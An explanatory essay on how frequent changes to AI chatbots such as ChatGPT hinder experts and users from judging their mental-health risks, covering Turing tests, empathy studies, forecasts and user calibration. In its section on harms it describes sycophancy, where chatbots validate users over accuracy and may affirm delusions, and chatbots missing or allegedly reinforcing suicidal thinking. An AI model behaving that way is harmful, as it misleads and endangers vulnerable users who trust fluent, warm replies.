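# How rapid change in AI chatbots affects the ability of experts and the public to judge their risks

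## What does it mean to judge the risk of a chatbot that keeps changing?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary written or spoken language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot work in the same way. People mostly use chatbots to look things up and get work done, but a sizeable minority also talk to them about loneliness, anxiety and more serious problems. Psychiatrists and governments want to know whether this use is safe.

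The risks of a chatbot are hard to judge, and constant change makes them harder to judge. Someone who tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 tested a different program from the one called ChatGPT in December 2026, so a warning or an all-clear from that test may no longer apply. To tell when it does, one has to know what a chatbot is made of and exactly what a judgement of its risk is about.

### From scripts to language models

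The first chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it to imitate a Rogerian therapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks into open questions. ELIZA searched what a person typed for key words and answered with a phrase Weizenbaum had prepared for them. Chatbots ran on the same sort of if–then rules for decades afterwards, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026).

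The risks of an older scripted chatbot are easier to judge because a psychologist can read the whole script. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, note that researchers seldom studied the safety of these programs, largely because careful writing of the content removed most of the danger. But a user who said something the scriptwriter had not foreseen, such as a vague remark about feeling hopeless, could get a stock reply that missed the point.

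Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text until it can predict how a passage is likely to continue. The model then writes each reply piece by piece, choosing among probable continuations, so the same message can get different answers at different times. Nobody can list all the possible replies and read them beforehand, so testers have to rely on a sample.

Testers can easily miss rare failures. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous reply. The chance that a tester sees none in *n* independent conversations is 0.999 to the power *n*, so a tester who runs 100 conversations will see none about nine times in ten. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs roughly 3,000 conversations. Even then, the results apply only to one model, with one set of instructions, in the kinds of conversation the tester thought to try.

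Some developers have responded by bringing back scripted replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built specifically for mental health. The chatbot in one study stopped using ChatGPT when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm, and instead gave fixed replies that pointed users to crisis lines. Experts can check these replies by reading them, as they could with older scripted chatbots, but they still have to test sample conversations to see whether the detector responds when it should.

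### The parts of a chatbot and how each can change

A chatbot consists of a language model and the software around it. Developers put standing instructions (the "system prompt") before every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. A memory adds facts from earlier chats. Tools let the chatbot search the web or open a file, and filters screen messages for danger. A router may send a message to one of several models. The interface can include a voice. A change to any of these can change what the user reads or hears.

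The most visible change is a new model. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, followed by a warmer GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.3 Instant arrived in March 2026, and in May, NDTV reported, GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for everyone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the arrival of GPT-6 in October. ChatGPT therefore got six new models in fourteen months. In the October release, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, so two friends discussing "ChatGPT" may be describing different models.

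Other changes leave the name alone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* offer a run of dated examples:

- On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, with training to detect and respond better to signs of mental distress. The name stayed the same.
- On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make the chatbot more conversational.
- On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends working on an answer, and by mistake also cut the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more thought. It restored that setting on 4 February, twenty-five days later.
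- In the autumn of 2025 its router was sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models. After the October update, it began sending many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

The last example matters most for mental health, because a researcher who sent ChatGPT a set of calm questions in those months may never have tested the model that answered people in crisis.

In June 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paid voice mode more natural intonation and better expression of certain emotions, including empathy. The voice and text models can differ. When OpenAI retired the text version of GPT-4o, it said that voice ran on a different, though similar, model and would continue. Since September 2026, voice chats can also draw on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. Neowin reported that ChatGPT now shows users some of the saved memories and past chats behind a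 personalised answer. Because of this personalisation, a tester with a new account sees a different chatbot from a user who has confided in it for two years.

A chatbot can even change in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on its successors. Someone who had confided in GPT-5.1 over the winter could return to the same chat and get replies from a different model.

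Many of these changes are improvements, and some are repairs. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. But good and bad changes look alike to outsiders, and only some of them come with a new version number.

### Capability, behaviour and risk

People arguing about chatbots often conflate capability, behaviour and risk. Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions. Behaviour is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Risk is how likely and how severe harm is for particular people at a given scale of use.

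Work by Vowels and colleagues illustrates the gap between the first two. They turned the experiences of 180 people who had lived through suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse into short written cases, and asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet (both now old models) to assess them. The models identified the type of danger with high accuracy, though they were less accurate on suicidality than on the rest. Yet in an earlier study from the same group, a therapy chatbot called Amanda, running on GPT-4o, detected risk in only a minority of the cases where a human coder did. When one participant described severe anxiety, the chatbot didn't ask about it.

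The comparison is rough, since the models and the tasks differed. But the result isn't paradoxical, because assessing danger when asked is a different task from noticing it unprompted while being supportive about something else. In a further study, the team gave Amanda a "supervisor", a second GPT-4o model that watched for risk, and a separate assessor to ask the structured questions. In simulated conversations, this arrangement completed full risk assessments most of the time. This suggests that developers can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal without waiting for a more capable model, and that greater capability doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will assess risk.

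Risk brings in the people on the other end. As a first approximation:

expected harm = number of people exposed × chance of harm to each × severity of that harm

Many people in severe distress use chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate rests on the company's own classifiers. If a chatbot handled 99 in 100 of a million such people well, it would still fail 10,000. If the developer then halved the failure rate while the number of distressed users doubled, it could truthfully report a safer chatbot, but the chatbot would still fail 10,000 people and an emergency department would see no difference.

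A gain in capability can also reduce one risk while increasing another. A chatbot with better memory, for example, might recall that a user mentioned an overdose in the spring, which gives it a much better chance of recognising a crisis when she writes late at night that she is tired of all this. But the same memory makes it feel like someone who knows her, is always awake and never gets bored, so she may come to prefer it to her friends. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports research that found benefit and damage together. The question of whether a new version is safer may therefore have no single answer.

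### The harms at issue

Diel and colleagues sorted 119 articles on mental health harms and counted 22 kinds of risk or harm in the conceptual papers alone, from privacy breaches to the sudden shutdown of a service. Four of these recur often below.

The most serious risk is that someone in danger tells a chatbot so, perhaps indirectly, and it carries on as before. Olisaeloka and colleagues found documented cases in which even chatbots built for mental health missed suicidal thoughts. Several lawsuits go further and allege that general-purpose chatbots reinforced the suicidal thinking of users who later died. Diel and colleagues rightly treat these as allegations that no court has settled.

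Chatbots may also reinforce delusions. Language models tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with and validate users at the expense of accuracy, so they may affirm a user's belief that the neighbours are transmitting thoughts. Clinicians have described cases of reinforced delusions, but research is limited, and only seven of the 119 articles dealt mainly with psychosis.

Far more articles (36) study dependence, but they agree less about what it is. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Users report something milder. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2026 in which 39% of users said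 they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. The 39% figure concerns thinking more than feeling, so it shouldn't be quoted as a rate of emotional dependence.

Chatbots can also give bad advice. Language models sometimes make false statements confidently ("hallucinations"), and a wrong claim about stopping a medicine reads as smoothly as a correct one.

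These harms take different amounts of time to appear. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot misses a crisis, but dependence may take months to develop. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for only about four months, so a six-month study of people's attachment to it would have continued after the model was removed.

### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Published estimates run from under 3% to over half, which sounds hopeless until one looks at whom the researchers asked and about what.

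The figure that drew most attention in November 2026 came from a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, wrote that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for such support. The study's preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% of 584 adult AI users had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, adds that the participants were Israeli and that a single occasion was enough to count. The 29.3% is therefore the share of Israeli AI users in the study who had sought such support at least once, not the share of all adults who use a chatbot as a therapist.

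About a fifth of American chatbot users turn to chatbots for emotional support, not so far from the Israeli result. The share of all US adults is lower, at one in ten, because only about half use chatbots at all. These figures are based on *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, which also found that a smaller share used chatbots for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that one in five of all adults under 30, not just chatbot users, use them for emotional support.

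Broader survey questions produce higher figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults online have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots, which include getting advice on life decisions and rehearsing a romantic conversation. A third of that group regard the chatbot as a friend. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* gives the highest figure, from a George Mason University survey of 507 US adults in which 53.6% used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That share is at least as large as the share who used a chatbot for any purpose in Pew's survey two months later. The two results are hard to reconcile, and Pew's deserves more weight because its sample was ten times as large.

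The lowest figure is for secondary school students in England. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 students used chatbots for this purpose, and nearly all of those who did were also getting help elsewhere.

For adults who already use chatbots, between a fifth and a third seems a fair working estimate. The 47% figure may be more troubling. In the Israeli study, distress was the main predictor of use, so the people most likely to ask a chatbot for support are also those a bad reply could hurt most. A one-off survey can't show whether distress leads to use or use leads to distress.

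### Who has to judge, and what they need to know

Users are the first to judge a chatbot's risks, and they usually do so alone. They have to decide whether a given reply is true and fits their situation, and whether it persuades them because it is right or because it is pleasant. General wariness may not help them much. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 39% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the reverse. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt such people, yet this age group uses them most for emotional support.

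Clinicians learn about the consequences later and secondhand. A psychiatrist needs to know whether a patient talks to a chatbot, about what and for how long, and how it responds. She also needs up-to-date knowledge of how chatbots fail, because the failures she read about last year may no longer occur and new ones may have appeared.

Regulators have to judge a product across everyone who uses it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, is considering how to handle mental health tools built on language models, and several states have already passed laws. Regulators need to know how often harm occurs and roughly who suffers it. Unlike the other two groups, they also have to decide how much a chatbot can change before earlier evidence no longer applies to the version on sale.

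## How quickly have chatbots become more fluent and emotionally responsive?

In short typed conversations, people can no longer reliably tell the best language models from humans. Since 2023, readers have also tended to rate chatbots' written replies as more empathetic than doctors'. The speed of the change is harder to establish. Researchers have tracked general capability on a common scale, but they have usually measured warmth once per study, with different questions, raters and models each time.

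Fluency is how natural and well phrased a chatbot's language is, whether or not it is true. Emotional responsiveness is how well the chatbot detects feelings in what a person writes or says and responds appropriately. Most studies measure something close to these qualities. Some test whether a judge mistakes the chatbot for a human. Others measure "perceived empathy", which is how understood or cared for a reader feels when reading a reply, or thinks another person would feel.

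### General capability

The best record of change is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It addresses a problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to score models. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because a test that was difficult for the models of 2022 is too easy for those of 2026, and the older models would have scored near zero on a test that is difficult for today's.

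Epoch AI borrows its solution from the statistics of school examinations. It gives every model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*, which is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published scores at once. No model has to be tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores can be used to compare the two, much as an examiner can compare two years' exams when some pupils took both.

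A model whose capability (*C*) equals a benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%. The expected score rises to 88% when *a*(*C* − *D*) reaches 2, 98% at 4, and 99.8% at 6. These equal steps add 38 points, then 10, then about 2, so a harder benchmark is needed to measure further improvement. Ratings of empathy have the same problem, but nobody has built a comparable series of harder tests for them.

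Only differences on the index have meaning. The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "twice as capable" as one at 75. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses a version of the index that sets GPT-5 at 150 and draws on about 165 models. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at 142.0 and its Claude Opus 4.5 is at 149.9. Anthropic released them nine months apart in 2025, but Opus is also the company's more powerful line, so the 7.9-point gap doesn't reflect nine months of progress alone.

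The index tracks scores over time, but it doesn't measure emotional behaviour. Its benchmarks mostly test skills such as mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning. A chatbot's manner depends partly on separate training, so two models with the same score can respond quite differently to a frightened person.

### Telling a chatbot from a human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Two formats of the test are in use. In the two-party format, a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In the three-party format, a judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and has to pick the person. The three-party format is harder for the machine. Its results are also easier to interpret, because judges who are right 50% of the time are doing no better than chance, whereas in the two-party format suspicious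 judges also reject real people.

The closest thing to a time series comes from Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and their collaborators, who have run both two-party and three-party Turing tests. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the two-party results below for GPT-4 and for ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from 1966. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the three-party results and the figure for GPT-4o.

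| System | Format | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Two-party | 22% |
| GPT-4 | Two-party | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Two-party | 77% |
| ELIZA | Three-party, 5 minutes | 23% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Three-party, 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Three-party, 5 minutes | 73% |
| ELIZA | Three-party, 15 minutes | 17% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Three-party, 15 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-5 | Three-party, 15 minutes | 59% |

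In the study of five-minute conversations, 284 students and online workers played 1,023 games. Judges decided that GPT-4.5, not the real person, was the human nearly three times in four. This is a large improvement over earlier three-party tests, in which judges spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

The last row does not show that GPT-5 is less humanlike than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time the researchers ran the longer test, so they couldn't retest it. They recruited only online workers for the longer test, and among such workers LLaMa's score also fell, from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen. LLaMa was the same model with the same kind of instructions in both tests, so some of the apparent drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (76% to 59% among online workers) probably comes from the conditions. With about 150 games for each model, chance could account for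 the rest.

The instructions mattered as much as the model. All the language models in the table were told to play a character, which in the three-party tests was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When GPT-4.5 was told only to convince the judge that it was human, its score fell to 36%. GPT-4o scored 21% with the same instruction, slightly below ELIZA. Capability and behaviour differ here too, since the models can pass for human but don't in ordinary use, and most developers don't want them to.

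Scores also depend on judges' expectations. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude, and they didn't expect an AI to be. If people learn over the next year to recognise chatbots' habits, a better model could score worse. Jones and Bergen make much the same point about their own results. This dependence on expectations limits how well any such test can track progress.

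Other groups have had mixed results. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online game with more than 1.5 million players, in which people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish with only 36 games, in which 47% of final verdicts were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. People did better in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where they told humans from machines with 72% accuracy. The machines' messages there were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which probably made them easier to spot. People were best at spotting the largest model, so greater capability didn't make the machines harder to detect.

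Wellyanto and colleagues also tried a harder task, imitating one particular person. They gave a system ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell it from the real researcher. The participants chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to distinguish from guessing.

Whether a chatbot can pass as human matters little for emotional support, since people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a chatbot. The tests do show that judges can no longer identify a well-instructed model by its awkward language in a short typed exchange. They can't show much further improvement in fluency, because judges already pick the model as the human more often than they pick the real person, which leaves little room for a higher score.

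### Empathy in written replies

The best-known comparison of chatbots with doctors tested a now outdated model, GPT-3.5. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 health questions that doctors had answered on an online forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians who did not know who had written each reply rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52.

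Most later studies had similar results. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 favoured the chatbot. Both exceptions were in dermatology. To combine studies that used different scales, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Across 13 studies, chatbots were rated 0.87 standard deviations higher than clinicians. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time.

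Richter and colleagues got a larger figure, 1.02, from four studies. The increase from 0.87 in 2025 to 1.02 in 2026 is not good evidence of a rising trend, because Richter and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2025, and at least three of their four studies were also in the earlier review. The margins of error also overlap almost completely (0.54 to 1.20 for the first estimate, 0.44 to 1.60 for the second). A third estimate, by Desmond Ong and colleagues, covers emotional support more broadly and is lower, at 0.54. All 19 of its comparisons favoured AI, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

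Howcroft and colleagues found a larger chatbot advantage for GPT-4 (1.03) than for GPT-3.5 (0.51), which hints at progress between models, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Among the GPT-3.5 studies alone, results ranged from 0.99 in favour of human dermatologists to 1.91 in favour of the chatbot. That spread is more than five times the gap between the models, so the choice of questions, doctors and raters mattered far more than the version. One study put the same cancer questions to both models, and its raters preferred GPT-4. This is better evidence that GPT-4 was warmer, but it covers only a single step between two models that are now very old. The pooled estimates don't cover GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or anything later.

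Readers already found chatbots' replies warm in 2023, but nobody has shown how much warmer the replies have become since.

#### What the ratings measure

Length may partly explain why raters find chatbots' replies more empathetic than people's, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one study reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues, ChatGPT gave both full and brief answers to questions about plastic surgery, and the brief ones were not rated significantly more empathetic than clinicians' answers. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters found Llama 3.1's replies more empathetic than those of human writers with a background in psychology, even though Llama's averaged 147 words and the humans' averaged 234.

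Gueorguieva and colleagues think the models have learned a formula that people like. They divided replies into ten kinds of move, such as validating a feeling, offering advice or asking a question. A typical model reply begins by restating what the person said and telling them their feelings make sense, then gives advice and information. This opening pattern fitted about nine in ten model replies and 61% of human replies. GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in only 6% of its replies, and Qwen2.5 in about 1%.

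Someone in trouble can feel understood when a chatbot paraphrases her well, although the paraphrase adds no new information about her. A clinician would often want to ask her something first.

The same researchers tested newer versions of the three models on 1,000 posts. The models still paraphrased and validated in nearly every reply, but they gave advice and information less often. GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies, compared with 55% for GPT-4o, and information in 94%, compared with 58%. The posts were different this time, which may explain some of the drop. Counting these behaviours seems a better way to track change than collecting more ratings, because counts can show a difference even when readers like both versions equally.

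Those ratings are also weak evidence of what it is like to use a chatbot for weeks. In the review by Howcroft and colleagues, every rater was an observer rather than the person who had asked for help. Richter and colleagues found no study with repeated conversations or any follow-up. They do describe one exception to the usual result, a study in which ChatGPT and specialists answered questions about inflammatory bowel disease and scored about the same on empathy overall (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). However, raters judged ChatGPT less empathetic on excerpts from consultations with several exchanges. These excerpts are only a subset of one study, but they are closer to how people use chatbots than single replies are.

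Most of the comparisons also hid who had written the reply, whereas chatbot users know that AI wrote it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies in which 6,282 participants rated identical AI-written replies as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. It is unclear whether labelling the replies as AI-written removes the chatbot's lead. The lead disappeared in one experiment mentioned by Howcroft and colleagues, once people learned that AI had helped write the replies, but it remained in another included by Richter and colleagues. A higher rating also doesn't make people choose the chatbot. When participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* could decide where to seek empathy, they preferred a person.

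A chatbot's ratings also depend on what it is compared with. A doctor's two-line forum post is easy to outscore. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses* compared chatbots only with one another, using questions from young melanoma survivors. ChatGPT scored 6.36 for understanding and 5.35 for emotional responsiveness, which the researchers regarded as only a moderate emotional connection. Copilot and Gemini scored lower.

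### Emotional-intelligence tests

In some tests of emotional intelligence, people read about a situation, such as a colleague losing a promotion, and choose the emotion she most likely feels or the response most likely to help. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five such tests to six language models. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of the tests. GPT-4 also wrote new questions, which were about as difficult as the originals when people tried them.

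This is strong evidence that models can identify what people tend to feel and what usually helps. But the models all came from about the same period, so their scores can't show how quickly chatbots have improved. A multiple-choice test also prompts the model to look for an emotion, so it can't show whether a chatbot would notice one without that cue.

*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between understanding another person's feelings and sharing them. On standard psychological tests, the models did well at understanding feelings but scored significantly below humans at sharing them. The low score is hard to interpret because tests of shared feeling were designed for people, who have feelings to report, while a model's answers may depend mainly on how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

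Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, pooled eight studies of screening for problems such as depression and suicide risk. GPT-3 caught 61% of true cases, GPT-3.5 caught 70% and GPT-4 caught 83%. GPT-4 may well have been better, but these studies can't establish it because the margin of error for GPT-4 runs from 38% to 97%, which includes the other two estimates.

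When researchers have scored several generations of chatbots the same way, the scores have clustered near the top of the scale. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave three OpenAI models the same emotional conversations. All three averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for empathy, although their handling of crises changed. The models may have been equally empathetic, but half the conversations scored 9 or above, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

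### Voice conversation

Spoken conversation is further behind, on the evidence so far. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human, making 2,968 judgements in all. They judged the voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They correctly identified real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

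The researchers had set fairly generous conditions for the systems. They threw out recordings in which a system said it was a machine, evened out the pauses, and dropped many human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems couldn't yet interrupt in the same way. The systems still failed to pass as human, mainly because of their regular rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, lack of hesitation and flat expression of emotion. They came close to humans on logic and on remembering what someone had just said.

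Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar. Jones and Bergen found that knowing a lot about chatbots gave no such advantage in text. This difference suggests that synthetic voices in 2025 still had faults that people could learn to hear.

These judgements ended in September 2025, and OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's voice mode since then, so the low scores shouldn't be taken to describe the voices people hear in December 2026. Li and colleagues built their game to run for a long time, so it could eventually track change over time. The company Scale AI has set up another ongoing comparison. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown*, users talk with voice models and vote for the one they prefer, and the app then moves them to the winner, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. Because these votes only rank models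 against each other, they can't show how much the whole field has changed. When VentureBeat reported on it, the comparison did not yet cover conversations in which both sides can interrupt.

Neither project tests whether a voice system detects that the person speaking to it is crying, which is what a clinician would most want to know. The listeners in Li and colleagues' study judged only how human the system sounded.

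### Did experts see it coming?

Turing predicted that by about 2000, a machine would play the imitation game well enough to fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In the two-party test, ELIZA fell short of this threshold, fooling judges 22% of the time, while GPT-4 easily passed it at 54%. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, more than two decades later than Turing expected such a machine.

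More recently, experts have tended to underestimate chatbots. In 2019 the Topol Review, which the British government commissioned to plan for new technology in the health service, described "empathy and compassion" as an essential human skill that AI could not replicate. Four years later clinicians were rating ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic than doctors'. The review may still be right about compassion in a fuller sense, but many readers evidently can't tell the difference from written replies.

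In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well the best language models would do by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

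The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checks the predictions whose outcomes are now known. Across three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. For the Olympiad result alone, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

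Both groups therefore underestimated progress, though the specialists did so by less. This evidence is limited because there were only four questions and their answers are related, so if one model improves faster than expected, several forecasts are wrong at once. It still gives a psychiatrist or regulator good reason to doubt that next year's chatbots will be much like this year's.

These forecasts all concern mathematics and reading, and the same people might have done better or worse at predicting emotional responsiveness. The Finnish study includes a small prediction about conversation. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their expectation that judges would beat chance because the local language and culture should make a model easier to identify, but the judges did not beat chance.

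## Can users tell whether a fluent, warm chatbot is safe?

Users can tell whether a chatbot writes well and sounds kind. In experiments they have been much worse at telling whether it is right, and they have often preferred a chatbot that agrees with them to a more accurate one. Users understandably rely on fluency and warmth, which help them judge other people fairly well, but these signs can't help them tell good replies from bad ones when every reply is fluent and warm.

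### How fluency and warmth mislead

Someone who asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking an antidepressant usually can't check the answer herself, so she judges it by how it is written. A smooth reply seems to come from someone who knows the subject, a long one from someone who took trouble over it, and a confident one from someone with reason to be confident. A warm reply seems well-intentioned, since people who sound warm usually mean to help. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) notes that psychologists documented these shortcuts decades ago, and that people rely on them more when they are short of time or have too much to think about.

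Fluency and warmth are useful signs in people because they are hard to fake. A doctor who explains a drug clearly usually understands it, and a friend who writes two careful pages at midnight has given up sleep to do so. A language model produces both kinds of text in seconds, whether or not the content is right.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much a sign is worth:

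odds that a reply is right, given the sign = odds beforehand × (share of right replies with the sign ÷ share of wrong replies with it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human advisers and a chatbot both give right answers four times in five. The advisers phrase 90% of their right answers well, but only 30% of their wrong ones. Good phrasing therefore triples the odds that an adviser's answer is right, from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, which is a 92% chance. The chatbot phrases 99% of its answers well, whether they are right or wrong, so a well-phrased answer from it still has only an 80% chance of being right. A reader who judges the chatbot's phrasing as she would an adviser's will expect one well-phrased answer in 13 to be wrong, when one in five is.

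A better model makes fewer mistakes, so trust is justified more often. But its remaining mistakes read as well as the rest of its writing, so the reader still can't pick them out. *Plausibility as Failure* describes three rounds of tests in which evaluators noticed fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent.

### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can spot a wrong answer. The researchers showed 301 Americans questions with a language model's answer, usually with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, which ordinary users never see.

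They compared the two sets of probabilities in two ways. "Calibration error" is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence, took the difference in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

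If someone gives 90% confidence to each of ten answers and six are right, that confidence band has an error of 30 percentage points. The second measure, "discrimination", is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

People had much larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models. Their discrimination was only slightly better than guessing:

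| Model | Discrimination by the model's own probabilities | Discrimination by people reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People may overestimate the models' accuracy less in everyday use than they did in this study, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no reason to expect so many errors. However, this doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities helped to separate the two, but little of that information came through in what people read.

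A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. When an explanation began "I am not sure", people's confidence dropped, as it should. But people were more confident when explanations were long than when they were short, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations were about 115 words and the short ones 34.

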